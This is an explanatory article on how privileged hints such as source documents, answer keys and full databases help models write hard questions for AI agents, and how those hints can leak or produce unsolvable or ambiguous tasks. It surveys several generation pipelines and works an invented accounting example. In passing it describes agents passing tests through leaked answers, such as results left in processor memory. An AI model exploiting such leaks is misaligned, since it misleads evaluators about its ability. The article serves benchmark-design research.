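# Privileged hints in writing test questions for AI agents: how they make hard questions solvable, and how they can spoil the test

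## What a privileged hint is and why question writers need one

A privileged hint is information about a test question or its solution that someone making the test has but the AI agent taking it should not have. It can be the document behind the question, the correct answer, the record of a successful run, or the full contents of a database that the agent can only search piece by piece. Language models now write many of the questions used to test other language models, and a model with such a hint can write a harder question than it could answer unaided. The hint can also spoil the question if it leaks into the wording, or if the writer, knowing the answer, overlooks how little information the agent has.

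### The parts of a test question

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A tool-using agent is a language model that can also call software functions, known as tools, to do things like search a database, run code or place an order. The agent calls a tool, reads the result and uses it to choose the next call, sometimes for a long time. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 81 tool calls per task when the open-source model GLM-5.2 worked through their simulated personal-computer tasks.

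A test question for such an agent has more parts than an exam question for a person. The request is the text the agent reads, such as "buy a red mug". The tools are the functions the agent may call, and the environment is what they act on, here a simulated shop with products, customers and orders. The answer key is the answer or end state that the test counts as correct, and the verifier is the program or model that decides whether the agent reached it. The mug example comes from *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), which builds thousands of such environments automatically. For this request, the shop's database has to contain a red mug and the details of a user account, and a short piece of code checks the database after the agent finishes and returns yes or no.

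Verifiers often check the state of the environment because an agent's own report is poor evidence of success. Anthropic's guide to its testing practice, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The agent succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Checking the end state also allows an agent to pass when it reaches the right result in an unexpected way.

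An attempt is one complete run on one question. Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers run several attempts and report the pass rate, the share that succeed. A solver is any model or agent that attempts a question, whether to try the question out for the test's makers or to be tested. The generator is the model, or the chain of models and programs, that writes the questions and their answer keys. A test's validity is the degree to which its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure.

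### Why a model cannot simply write harder questions

People use generators mostly to save labour and money. For each question made by hand, someone has to write the request, fill the environment, work out a correct sequence of tool calls and confirm that the end state is reachable. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) put the human labour at 4.4 hours per task for OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, and 17 hours per task for TheAgentCompany, a test of office work. Their automatic pipeline produces a task with a recorded solution for about 60 cents.

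A model that writes questions from its own knowledge, however, tends to ask what it already knows. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), an early paper to use the term "privileged information", reports that ChatGPT scored above 97% on an earlier test whose questions a model had written from memory. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in self-play, a training method in which one model both writes and solves the problems. When the writer and solver share knowledge, the problems tend to become simple and repetitive. Factual errors in the questions and answers also compound, because nothing outside the model corrects them.

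Pushing such a generator towards harder questions makes its answer keys less accurate. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of a model to write mathematics questions and another to solve them. The solver answered each question ten times, and its most frequent answer became the key. The question-writing copy earned the most reward when about half of the answers agreed, which pushed it towards problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The questions did get harder over three rounds. A fixed version of the solver got 59% of the first round's questions right and 47% of the third round's. Meanwhile, the share of correct keys fell from 79% to 69% to 63%. The researchers checked the keys against answers from another model, GPT-4o, which they treated as true. GPT-4o presumably makes more mistakes on harder problems too, so its errors may account for some of the decline.

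A later study, *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger judge and found a deeper fault, which is that many of the questions were themselves invalid. The study reran R-Zero for five rounds and had the model GPT-5.6-Sol check 200 questions from each. The share of valid questions, meaning those without missing conditions, ambiguities or contradictions, fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. No answer key can be right for an invalid question. R-Zero's filter drops questions when the solver's answers agree too much or too little, and Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove ill-posed problems as well. Instead, the share of valid questions was lower after filtering, at only 27.64% in the fifth round. A likely reason is that the solver often gives nearly unanimous answers to a sound question of moderate difficulty, so the filter drops it as too easy, but gives mixed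 answers to a question with no right answer, so the filter keeps it. The questions were also less varied, with three types of problem making up 59.5% of a sample of that round's filtered questions.

These were mathematics training questions, written for use without tools. The weakness should carry over to agent tests, because it arises when the generator has only a model's own answers to check against.

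A privileged hint gives the question writer something else to check against. In Liu and colleagues' design, the model writes a question while looking at a document, takes the answer from the text, and later tries to solve the question without the document. Looking up an answer is easier than working it out, so the model can write a harder question than it could have managed alone. The target is a middle band of difficulty. *DAEDALUS* (2026), a system in which a model invents tasks for an agent to learn from, uses a prompt that specifies "challenging but solvable" tasks and excludes those the solver completes on the first attempt or never completes.

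### Three places where a hint can sit

Most hints go to the generator. Szot and colleagues give their generator the entire starting database when it writes a reference solution, the program that shows the task can be done. The program can therefore go straight to the right record, while the tested agent has to query for it. If only the generator has the hint, it need not affect the agent's score.

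A hint can also go to a solver that tries out the question during construction. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) gives its trial solver the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some details blanked out. The hint reveals, for instance, that the solver will have to send a certificate at some point, but not to whom or for how much. Wang and colleagues run six attempts on each candidate question and give a hint in three of them. Hints given to a trial solver change what test makers believe about a question, especially whether it has a solution and how hard it is.

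Finally, the hint can be in the question that the tested agent reads, sometimes because the testers put it there deliberately. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated project that scores an agent by the number of lamps, advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them raised one model's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. Comparing results on the same questions with and without the hint, as here, is called a hint ablation. Hidden information that reaches the solver by accident, through the request, the tools or the environment, is called leakage. Some pipelines guard against it. The *Agent-World* (2026) pipeline rewrites each finished request to obscure the names of the tools and the order of the steps. Wang and colleagues keep the request in a separate file and hold back the rationale, the reference solution and the verifier.

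### An invented example: the double payment

In this invented example, a small furniture maker keeps its accounts in a database of 140 suppliers and several thousand payments. The agent under test has three tools. `list_payments` shows the number, date, supplier and amount of each payment in a given month. `open_payment` takes a payment number and shows which invoice the payment settled and whether any money came back. `search_suppliers` finds suppliers by name or by product.

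The generator has access to the whole database at once. It finds that the company paid invoice 2291 from Corrie Brassware twice, on 4 March (payment 7102) and on 19 March (payment 7388). It writes the request "Which supplier did we pay twice for the same invoice in March, without getting the money back?" The answer key is "Corrie Brassware".

The agent starts with none of this. When it calls `list_payments` for March, it gets a long list in which three suppliers each received two equal payments. It can't see the information in the table's last two columns until it opens the individual payments.

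| Supplier | Two equal payments in March | Invoices they settled | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmore Haulage | £640 each | Two different invoices | None |
| Ostler Timber | £1,950 each | The same invoice | Second payment returned |
| Corrie Brassware | £3,180 each | The same invoice | None |

An agent that opens all six payments can rule out Dunmore, whose flat delivery charge explains the matching sums, and Ostler, which sent the money back. That takes seven tool calls and some care, which the generator didn't need because it already had the finished table.

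Now suppose the generator, which can also read what invoice 2291 was for, adds a detail to make the request sound natural: "Which supplier did we pay twice for the brass hinges?" Only one supplier sells brass hinges, so the agent searches the supplier list for that product and answers "Corrie Brassware" without looking at any payments. The verifier rightly marks the answer as correct, but the question no longer tests whether an agent can trace a double payment. It has lost its tool necessity, the property that nobody can answer it correctly without the tools it is meant to test.

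"Solvable" can mean either executable or discoverable. A task is executable if someone who knows how can complete it. In the example, the generator's reference solution opens payments 7102 and 7388, compares their invoice numbers and names the supplier. It runs without error, so the task is executable. A task is discoverable if a solver can find the solution from the question and the permitted tools alone. With the three tools above, the original request is discoverable too.

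If `list_payments` is removed, the reference solution still runs because the two payment numbers are written into it, but an agent can only find them by trying thousands of numbers. A loosely worded request can also make an agent fail, even with all the tools in place. "Which supplier did we pay twice in March?" fits all three companies in the table, so an agent can reasonably answer "Dunmore Haulage" and be marked wrong. The generator can easily miss the ambiguity because it selected the supplier before writing the question.

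Real pipelines face the same gap. Szot and colleagues keep a task only if the verifier returns no on the untouched database and yes after the reference program has run. This is a sensible check that the task is executable, but it does not show that the task is discoverable, because the program may use record numbers that the agent would first have to find. Keren and colleagues note that a reference sequence can run even when the request does not contain enough information, so they add a trial solver.

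### Three risks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a test question should be "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". Privileged hints can break this rule by letting an agent without the capability solve the question, or by leaving an agent with the capability unable to solve it.

If the answer leaks, an agent can succeed without the capability being tested. In the brass hinges example, the leak is in the question's wording, but the environment can leak answers too. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors. It left correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

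The opposite failure is a question that only someone with the hint could answer, so even a capable agent fails it. Anthropic describes a pattern found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The request asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the verifier looks only in the location its author had in mind, which the agent has to guess.

The third risk is distorted difficulty. A leaked answer makes the tested skill look easier than it is, and missing information makes it look harder. Across a whole test, the two errors can cancel out in the average score but still shrink the differences between agents. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 20 leak their answers, 20 are impossible without the hint and 60 are sound. An agent that can solve half of the sound questions scores 20 + 30 = 50, the same as it would on a flawless test. But an agent that can solve 90% of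 the sound questions scores 74 and one that can solve 10% scores 26, so the test shows a gap of 48 points between them when the real gap is 80.

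## How generators use hidden information to write hard questions

The published designs differ mainly in which part of the solver's work the hidden information lets the generator skip. Any part the generator skips also goes untested. For instance, if the generator starts from the right page, it doesn't test how hard that page is to reach.

### Source documents

AutoBencher (Li and colleagues, July 2024) is old for this field and gives the tested model no tools, but later agent pipelines adopted its central idea. Xie and colleagues, for example, cite it for the "information asymmetry" that their own system depends on.

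The generator, GPT-4, proposes a topic, such as the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, and a program fetches the most relevant Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 then uses the articles to write questions and answers. A model should be able to answer each question without the article, and the article should confirm the answer. The candidate, the model under test, sees only the question. For mathematics, the hint is Python code instead of an article. GPT-4 writes the code along with each question and uses its output as the answer key, while the candidate has to work out the answer unaided.

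Documents alone did not make the questions hard enough, because GPT-4 tended to propose famous topics. Li and colleagues therefore added a search for topics on which models fail. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, and a program records how many the model being tested answers correctly. Those scores go into the next round's prompt, which asks for topics with lower accuracy. To avoid trivia, the system keeps only topics whose Wikipedia article has had at least 500,000 views. The final selection also favors topics whose questions spread the models' scores apart or rank the models in an unexpected order.

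Difficulty here means the best model's error rate, and the generated sets were on average 22% more difficult than human-written ones. In history, the error rate rose from 10% on human-written questions to 44% on generated ones. The topic search accounts for a good part of the increase. Without it, the error rate on generated questions was 26% in history and 14% in science, compared with 40% on human-written science questions.

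Taking away the documents had a larger effect. When GPT-4 wrote economics questions without Wikipedia, the difficulty fell from 0.32 to zero, with the strongest models answering every question correctly and the median model scoring 95%. This is good evidence that the documents made harder questions possible. But the experiment compares two different sets of questions, so it can't show whether the questions written with Wikipedia were harder because of the facts they asked about or because they were worded awkwardly.

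Some of the wording is awkward. In a random sample that Li and colleagues print, one question asks what happened to the ammonoids, a group of shelled sea animals, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. According to the key, they "suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event". An expert would more likely describe the main event, which is what the question asks about. Another question asks for a byproduct of Henry Ford's decision to raise wages, and the key gives only one of several reasonable answers. Both questions are easy to answer with the article open. But when people wrote their own questions on the topics AutoBencher had found, those sets were also harder than the older tests, so the topics themselves contribute some real difficulty.

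The answer keys had an error rate of 5% overall, about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. Computer science PhD students checked the mathematics keys. For the other subjects, paid annotators compared each key with a paragraph from the source article, or with the whole article if the paragraph did not contain the answer. The 5% therefore mostly measures how often the keys disagree with their sources. An annotator who checked the ammonoid answer against its article would probably mark it correct.

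### The answer itself

An appendix to AutoBencher notes that a generator can also gain an advantage by working in the easier direction, since browsing the web at random is easier than looking for something in particular. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to train search agents. One model both writes and solves the questions. As writer, it receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches a copy of Wikipedia for facts about it, and writes a question with that answer. The writer can find the facts by searching for the name, whereas the solver has to work out the name from the facts.

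The writer earns more reward the more often the solver fails. On its own, this reward would favour questions that nobody can answer, so the system checks each question before using it. Simple rules remove any question that is empty, is very short or contains the answer. The writer must also search at least once, and at most ten times. The system then gives the solver every page those searches returned, and the solver must answer from these pages without a search tool. Only questions that it answers correctly go on to the real contest, in which the solver has the search tool but not the pages.

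The researchers found that this check can pass questions that are not discoverable. Suppose the writer has read five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" A solver with the same five pages can compare the dates and answer correctly, but a solver with the whole of Wikipedia cannot tell which five people the question means. To fix this, Lu and colleagues mix unrelated pages into the set the solver is given, so that the earliest-born person in it may be someone else.

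To measure what the check contributes, they trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several versions of the check and scored each trained model on existing tests. Multi-hop questions require facts from several pages.

| Version of the check | Average on three general-knowledge tests | Average on four multi-hop tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
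| Writer's pages only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Four unrelated pages added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Seven unrelated pages added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Training on unchecked questions brought almost no improvement, so nearly all of the gain depended on the check. The best number of unrelated pages is less certain. Adding one page gave a score of 36.9 on the multi-hop tests, slightly worse than adding none, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise.

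These scores show that checked questions are better training material, but they don't measure how many faulty questions remain. Four random pages are a poor sample of an encyclopedia, and a description that fits only one person in the pages checked may fit dozens elsewhere. As training went on, the solver's success rate in the contest rose and then dipped, which Lu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the writer had learned to set harder questions. They may be right, but R-Zero's questions also looked harder over time while a growing share of them were invalid.

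The check also does not show that a question requires tools, because the solver may remember the answer. This does little harm in training. The solver learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts at a question, so a question it always gets right has no effect. In a test, the same question would add a point to every agent's score.

### A finished run of tool calls

With scientific tools and customer databases, the generator can instead start from a sequence of tool calls and write a question to fit it. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SciForge, a pipeline that makes training data this way, drawing on 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The pipeline links two tools if the output of one can serve as the input of the other, picks a path through the links, fills in starting values such as an initial velocity, and runs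 the tools in order. A language model then turns the record of the run into a science problem, with the last output as the answer.

A problem written from such a record could easily repeat its intermediate results, and a solver could then skip the tools that produce them. SciForge therefore replaces exact intermediate values with vague descriptions, so that a turbidity of 47.3 becomes "slightly cloudy". But if a later step needs the exact figure and the starting values in the question don't lead to it, the solver can't complete that step. The generator may not detect this, because it has the number. As with Search Self-play, the reported benefit is in training. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 23.4% to 30.1% after training on 11,074 of these runs.

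Those percentages come from SciAgentBench, a separate test in the same paper. Its 259 tasks were adapted from existing science questions, not produced by SciForge. Shen and colleagues began with about 5,000 candidates and dropped those that four strong models answered correctly more than half the time on average. Such filtering can also raise the share of faulty questions. They kept tasks for which a run in their environment produced a complete solution, and asked experts to confirm that each one needed several steps of reasoning.

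They then tested models with and without the tools. GPT-5 completed 41.3% of the tasks with tools and 32.3% without. Claude Sonnet 4 gained more, going from 22.4% to 35.9%, while one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve. The average over all models was 28.3% with tools and 23.3% without. The researchers conclude that tools are "essential" for complex scientific problems, but their figures support a weaker claim. GPT-5 scored more than three quarters as high without tools as with them, so for that model a large part of the test does not require tools. The average gain from tools also varied by subject and was 8.4 points in the life sciences but only 2.5 in physics.

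TASTE, a system by Keren and colleagues, makes a test from tool sequences that it chooses before anything has happened in the environment. They argue that test writers who begin with a story cover only a narrow range of tool use. TASTE extends τ²-Bench, an existing test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company.

TASTE starts with a simple statistical model that picks each tool based on the previous two. A language model judges whether each sampled sequence could occur in real life, and the statistical model adjusts its probabilities to match. For example, it learns not to put a reservation change after a cancellation of the same reservation. For the airline, the share of plausible sequences rose from 6.7% with random choice to 86.7% after training. TASTE then groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and picks a typical one from each group, giving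 50 tasks for the airline and 114 for each of the other businesses.

At this point, Gemini 3 Flash writes the story, inventing a customer with a reason to need those tool calls and filling in the database records that the calls require. A program confirms that the sequence runs, and a trial solver attempts the task given the shuffled, partly blanked list of calls. Once a task passes, Gemini 3 Pro makes it harder without changing the correct sequence. It makes the customer vaguer or less cooperative and adds decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. The harder version must also pass the trial. If it fails, TASTE falls back on a simpler version.

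Agents did much worse on the new tasks. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate dropped from 82% to 56% for the airline, from 87% to 55% for the shop and from 94% to 61% for the telephone company. (The low of 28% in the paper's abstract is the rate of success in all three of three attempts.) Much of the drop comes from the last stage. In the airline and shop tasks, success rates were 36–55% lower after Gemini added its complications. The chosen sequences mainly add variety, more than doubling the number of distinct tool combinations, although sequences that are longer or change more records are also harder.

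Keren and colleagues have good evidence that impossible tasks don't explain the airline's drop, although a similar drop would occur if about a third of the new tasks were impossible and the rest were as easy as before. No pairing of agent and simulated customer solved 15 of the 278 tasks, but the researchers examined those 15 and judged them all valid.

Their evidence for the trial solver is less conclusive. They tested it on human-written τ²-Bench tasks, using a corrected edition of the benchmark to identify the faulty ones. All the airline tasks it accepted were sound, as were 97% of the shop tasks it accepted, though it also rejected about a fifth of the sound tasks overall. But only nine of the 86 shop tasks were faulty, and the published rates imply that the solver accepted two of them. If half of a batch of generated tasks were faulty, the same rates would make only about 79% of the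 accepted tasks sound. Nine tasks are too few to estimate precisely how often the solver accepts faulty tasks, and model-written tasks may have different faults from human-written ones.

### Solved pieces of a longer task

The sequences in TASTE have at most 15 calls. For longer work, such as an hour at a desktop computer, a generator may not be able to produce a correct run. AgentSynth, a pipeline by Xie and colleagues, avoids this problem by solving small tasks first and then combining them into the full task. Its output can be used for both testing and training.

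A language model receives a description of an imaginary user and a screenshot of a desktop, and proposes a small task that takes only a few actions. An agent attempts the task in at most ten steps, and a verifier judges the attempt from screenshots. If the agent completes only part of the task, another model rewrites the task to describe what the agent achieved. A model then looks at the current desktop and proposes a follow-up task. After up to six small tasks, a final model merges them into one request that gives the overall goal and leaves out the individual steps. The number of merged tasks sets the difficulty level, from 1 to 6.

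The tested agent gets the merged request and has to plan the whole job. Unlike the generator, it cannot change the task when it falls short. Xie and colleagues compared this arrangement with direct prompting, in which the same model writes a long task in one go and then tries to complete it.

| Method | Tasks for which the generator obtained a full solution | Success of the tested agent on those tasks |
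|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, easy | 64% | 60% |
| Direct prompting, medium | 33% | 51% |
| Direct prompting, hard | 11% | 48% |
| AgentSynth, level 1 | 65% | 62% |
| AgentSynth, level 3 | 57% | 20% |
| AgentSynth, level 6 | 52% | 14% |

When a generator is prompted directly for hard tasks, it can solve few of them, and those it does solve are not especially hard for other agents. With AgentSynth, the generator's success rate falls only slightly as the tasks become much harder for the tested agent. This comparison may understate AgentSynth's advantage, because the "hard" direct tasks were meant to take 20 to 30 actions, while AgentSynth's level 6 tasks typically take 40 to 60.

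But length alone could account for the whole decline. If an agent completes a single piece 62% of the time, and each piece is an independent trial, it will complete three in a row 24% of the time and six in a row 6% of the time. The measured rates were 20% and 14%. A test of whether an agent can avoid mistakes for 50 steps is useful, but a low score need not mean that the agent is bad at planning.

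Xie and colleagues also had people examine 100 of the tasks. They judged 91% to be feasible and realistic, and agreed with the verifier's decision on 88% of the attempts. In a separate trial, people completed 14 of 20 tasks from level 6. They had no record of the solved pieces, so their success is direct evidence that most of those tasks are discoverable. The six failures could be due to tedium, difficulty or something the merged request left out.

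The verifier's errors matter more on hard tasks. When the researchers altered successful runs so that they just missed the goal, for instance by saving a file under almost the right name, the verifier accepted 12% of them. Most failures are more obvious, but if an agent truly succeeds on 10 tasks in 100 and the verifier wrongly accepts even 5% of the other 90, nearly a third of the recorded successes will be false.

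### The whole database

SynthAPI, the pipeline behind the training tasks of Szot and colleagues, gives the generator access to everything in the simulated world. It produced 458,752 tasks in 64 invented apps. Unusually, the generator writes the request before the database, so it never has to search existing records for the requested item. A model starts with a list of things the app can do and writes a request such as "buy a red mug". It then writes the verifier, the records that the request needs, batches of distracting records, and finally the reference solution.

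This order avoids one danger of hidden information. The model writes the verifier from the request and the tool descriptions before any records exist, so it can't tie success to a particular record it has in mind. The instructions also require questions to ask for actions instead of answers in words, and actions are harder to get right by guessing.

The generator uses its view of the database to write the reference solution, which is a program. The instructions forbid this program to read or change the database directly, so it has to use the same public functions as the agent. But the generator can write record numbers into the program, so a successful run shows that the task can be done but doesn't show that the agent can find the information it needs. The agent has to find those record numbers itself and also find out which tools the app has.

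In a later stage, Szot and colleagues collected training examples by having the model GLM-5.2 attempt each task up to four times through the agent's own interface, without the hidden information. They discarded tasks that it never completed. This supplies part of the missing evidence, because a solver has completed every remaining task, so each one is discoverable unless the verifier was wrong. The filter also removes any task too hard for GLM-5.2. That is acceptable for training smaller models, but a test of the strongest agents needs those questions.

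Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 14.7% to 66.4% on the harder part of AppWorld, a human-designed test of agents that operate everyday apps. The researchers also used SynthAPI to make a test of 100 tasks in four new apps. Their largest model scored 20% on it before training and 69.8% afterwards, though part of that gain may come from familiarity with the pipeline's style.

### Notes on earlier failures

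A generator can also benefit from knowing about the solver. AutoBencher's list of topics and scores is a simple example, and *DAEDALUS* describes a more elaborate one. An agent practises on its tasks to collect written advice about an unfamiliar environment, which it can then consult during real work, so the tasks are neither a test nor training data in the usual sense.

One model, the explorer, tries out the environment, writes a task with conditions for success, and completes the task itself. A solver then attempts it. After each failure, another model writes or revises advice based on the failed attempt, and the solver tries again with that advice. The session ends after three successes in a row. The task is too easy if the solver never failed and too hard if it failed eight times. In either case, the explorer sees the outcome and revises the task, up to five times. The system then condenses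 the history of these revisions into guidelines for later sessions.

Over 90 sessions, the guidelines cut the number of revisions from 183 to 161 and the cost by 12%, and raised the share of sessions that produced usable advice from 87% to 91%. The agent's later performance did not change measurably. Surveying the environment before the first session cut revisions further, to 118.

A verdict of "too hard" doesn't distinguish an unclear task from a difficult one. The explorer's own success doesn't show that the task is clear, because the explorer already knew what the task was supposed to mean. A revision intended to make the task easier may also make it clearer, but the resulting guideline will still be about difficulty.

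*DAEDALUS* compares its generated tasks with an independent test, AppWorld. Nine models attempted 81 of the generated tasks and a set of AppWorld tasks, and in 34 of the 36 pairs of models, the same model did better on both sets. This suggests that the generated tasks measure much the same ability as AppWorld. It is weaker evidence about individual questions, because models that differ widely in general ability will rank similarly on many tests, including tests with a fair number of bad questions.

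### Why a successful generator is not yet a valid test

The table lists what each system is for, along with the check that bears most directly on whether a solver could succeed.

| Source | Purpose of the generated tasks | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Test, without tools | People compared keys with the source |
| Lu and colleagues | Training | Solver answered from the writer's pages |
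| Shen and colleagues (SciForge) | Training | Tools produced the answer in a real run |
| Keren and colleagues | Test | Trial solver succeeded with a partial hint |
| Xie and colleagues | Test and training | People attempted 20 of the hardest tasks |
| Szot and colleagues | Training, plus a small test | GLM-5.2 succeeded without a hint |
| *DAEDALUS* | Practice for an agent's memory | Solver succeeded three times with advice |

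It matters whether the questions are for training or testing because their faults show up differently. Bad training questions lead to a smaller gain on somebody else's test, as happened when Lu and colleagues removed their check. A new test has no such outside measure. An impossible question lowers every agent's score, but the maker of a hard test hopes to see low scores anyway. Leaked answers are no easier to spot, because an agent that uses them looks competent.

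Counting the questions that pass a generator's safeguards doesn't establish that they are valid, because most of the safeguards rely on the same hidden information as the questions. Li and colleagues gave their annotators the article, and Keren and colleagues gave their trial solver part of the solution. Success under those conditions rules out a wrong answer key or a broken database, but it leaves open whether the hint made up for something missing from the question. Wang and colleagues come closer to settling this by giving the hint in only some of the attempts.

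Even when an agent answers correctly without hints, the result doesn't show how it did so. An agent that buys the right mug may have compared the products as intended, or it may have taken the first one on the list. Finding out requires the record of its tool calls and a score on the same question with the tools removed. Among these systems, only SciAgentBench has a published comparison of scores with and without tools, and its questions came from older tests.

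## What a hinted success and a failed attempt can prove

Test makers conclude that a task can be done when a solver completes it with a hint, and that it is hard when solvers without a hint keep failing. Both results are easy to obtain, but both conclusions can be wrong, and elementary probability shows how.

### From success with a hint to success without it

Research on training provides a formal link between the two pass rates. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train small models on mathematics problems. The solver learns nothing from a problem it fails in all eight attempts, so another model that can see the reference solution writes a hint, and the solver tries again. The hint is useful only if the solver can later succeed without it. Xia and colleagues therefore measure hint reliance, which is how much a correct attempt depended on the hint.

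A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an attempt gives the probability of the whole attempt. Hint reliance compares the probability of the same attempt with and without the hint in the prompt.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ (tau) | One attempt, meaning everything the solver writes from start to finish |
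| P(τ) | Probability that the solver writes exactly this attempt, given only the question |
| P_h(τ) | The same probability when the prompt also contains the hint |
| p | Pass rate without the hint |
| p_h | Pass rate with the hint |
| ρ (rho) | Hint reliance: the average of log[P_h(τ) / P(τ)] over correct attempts made with the hint |

The logarithms are natural, and exp reverses them. The log ratio is 0 for an attempt that is equally likely with and without the hint, 1.1 for one that is three times as likely with the hint, and 13.8 for one that is a million times as likely with it.

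Xia and colleagues give the example of a solver that fails to simplify x² − 5x + 6. The hint "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy the solver might have found anyway. A hint stating that the expression equals (x − 2)(x − 3) gives the solver the result of that step, so correct attempts that follow are likely to have higher reliance on the hint.

The link to pass rates takes only a few steps. The probability of a particular correct attempt is the probability of being correct at all, times the probability of this attempt among the correct ones. With the hint, that is P_h(τ) = p_h · P_h(τ | correct), and without it, P(τ) = p · P(τ | correct). Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

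log[P_h(τ) / P(τ)] = log(p_h / p) + log[P_h(τ | correct) / P(τ | correct)].

Now average both sides over the correct attempts made with the hint. The left side becomes ρ. The term log(p_h / p) stays as it is, because it is the same for every attempt. The average of the last term is a standard quantity in statistics, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D here. It measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct attempts. So

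ρ = log(p_h / p) + D.

D is zero if the hint leaves the mix unchanged and positive otherwise. It is never negative, so log(p_h / p) cannot be larger than ρ, and rearranging gives the transfer bound:

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ).

Suppose a solver passes 60% of the time with a hint, so p_h = 0.6. If ρ is 1.1, then exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the solver must pass at least 20% of the time without the hint. If ρ is 20, the bound guarantees a success rate of only about one in 800 million, which is too low to be useful.

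But a high reliance does not show that the solver needs the hint, because ρ combines a change in the pass rate with a change in how correct attempts look. Xia and colleagues noticed that if they introduced a hint with a phrase like "Here is a hint to help you", the solver tended to write "Given the hint", which raised its reliance. Suppose that, without the hint, the solver would write those words once in a million attempts, and that the hint changes nothing else. Then ρ is 13.8, even though the pass rate is the same with and without the hint. ρ is also 13.8, and the bound is therefore the same, if the hint instead contains a six-digit code that the solver has to enter and could otherwise only guess, but in that case the pass rate is a million times lower without the hint.

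### Why long attempts weaken the guarantee

The log ratio of a whole attempt is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. A single token's log ratio can be positive or negative, but text written with a hint is on average more likely with the hint than without it, so the sum tends to grow with length. For an agent, only the tokens it writes count, because tool results cancel out as long as the environment responds to the same calls in the same way.

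On the tasks that Wang and colleagues built, the model GLM-5.2 wrote an average of 20,600 tokens. If a hint made each of those tokens 0.1% more likely, ρ would be about 20. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured hint reliance on these tasks. But a hint could easily have an effect of that size by changing the agent's choice of words or the order in which it opens files, even if the agent would have succeeded without the hint.

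Xia and colleagues' own attempts are shorter, at 8,192 tokens or fewer, but length causes trouble there too, so in practice they divide each attempt's log ratio by its number of tokens before averaging. The result is a score used in training, where the hint-writing model is rewarded more for hints that score low. This seems to work. A solver with 7 billion parameters averaged 44.2% on mathematics tests with the score and 42.7% without it, and a 3-billion-parameter solver improved from 23.7% to 24.6%. The hints also became shorter and more general. For a problem about the diagonal of a trapezoid, the hint written without the score was 97 words long and gave the line to draw and the theorem to apply. The hint written with the score was 27 words long and only pointed to a triangle. The solver passed 50% of the time with the long hint and 13% with the short one.

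The score may be good for ranking hints, but the proof no longer applies once the log ratio is divided by length. Suppose the attempt in the six-digit code example is 20,000 tokens long. Its reliance of 13.8 becomes 0.0007 per token, because the few tokens that matter are averaged with thousands of others. Putting that number into the formula in place of ρ would give a pass rate of almost 60% without the hint, when the true rate is less than one in a million.

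An experiment with agents shows how misleading an average over tokens can be. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) modified ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. In their version, completing a chore reveals a key, and the verifier checks only whether the agent submits the right key. Given a hint containing only the key, a 4-billion-parameter model passed 98.1% of the time. The researchers then trained the model to act without the hint as it would with the hint, but it did not improve at all.

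They also measured how much each of four hints changed the model's token probabilities on average, and the bare key changed them least. That low figure is useful for choosing training material, because the key has nothing to teach. But a test maker can't take it as evidence of low reliance on the hint, because a model can rely heavily on the key even when the average change is small. Zou and colleagues measured attempts made without the hint, so their figure is not the same as Xia and colleagues' score, but both are averages over tokens and can hide large changes in the few tokens that matter most.

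Computing reliance also requires the solver's token probabilities, and the result applies only to that solver, not to the other agents that will take the test. A test maker who wants to know the pass rate without the hint is usually better off removing the hint and running the solver again.

### A hinted success shows that a task is executable

A hinted success proves that some series of actions satisfies the verifier. If the verifier checks the work itself, the success also proves that the task is executable. It doesn't prove this in Zou and colleagues' modified household, where a model can submit the key without doing the chore. Neither success shows that the task is discoverable, because the solver had information that the question and the tools may not supply.

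Ambiguous requests are especially hard to catch this way. In the furniture maker example, the request "Which supplier did we pay twice in March?" fits three companies. If a trial solver gets a hint to compare payments 7102 and 7388, it opens them, answers "Corrie Brassware" and passes. The hint was meant to help with the method, but it also determined which of the three companies the solver named. The question then goes into the test with its ambiguity undetected.

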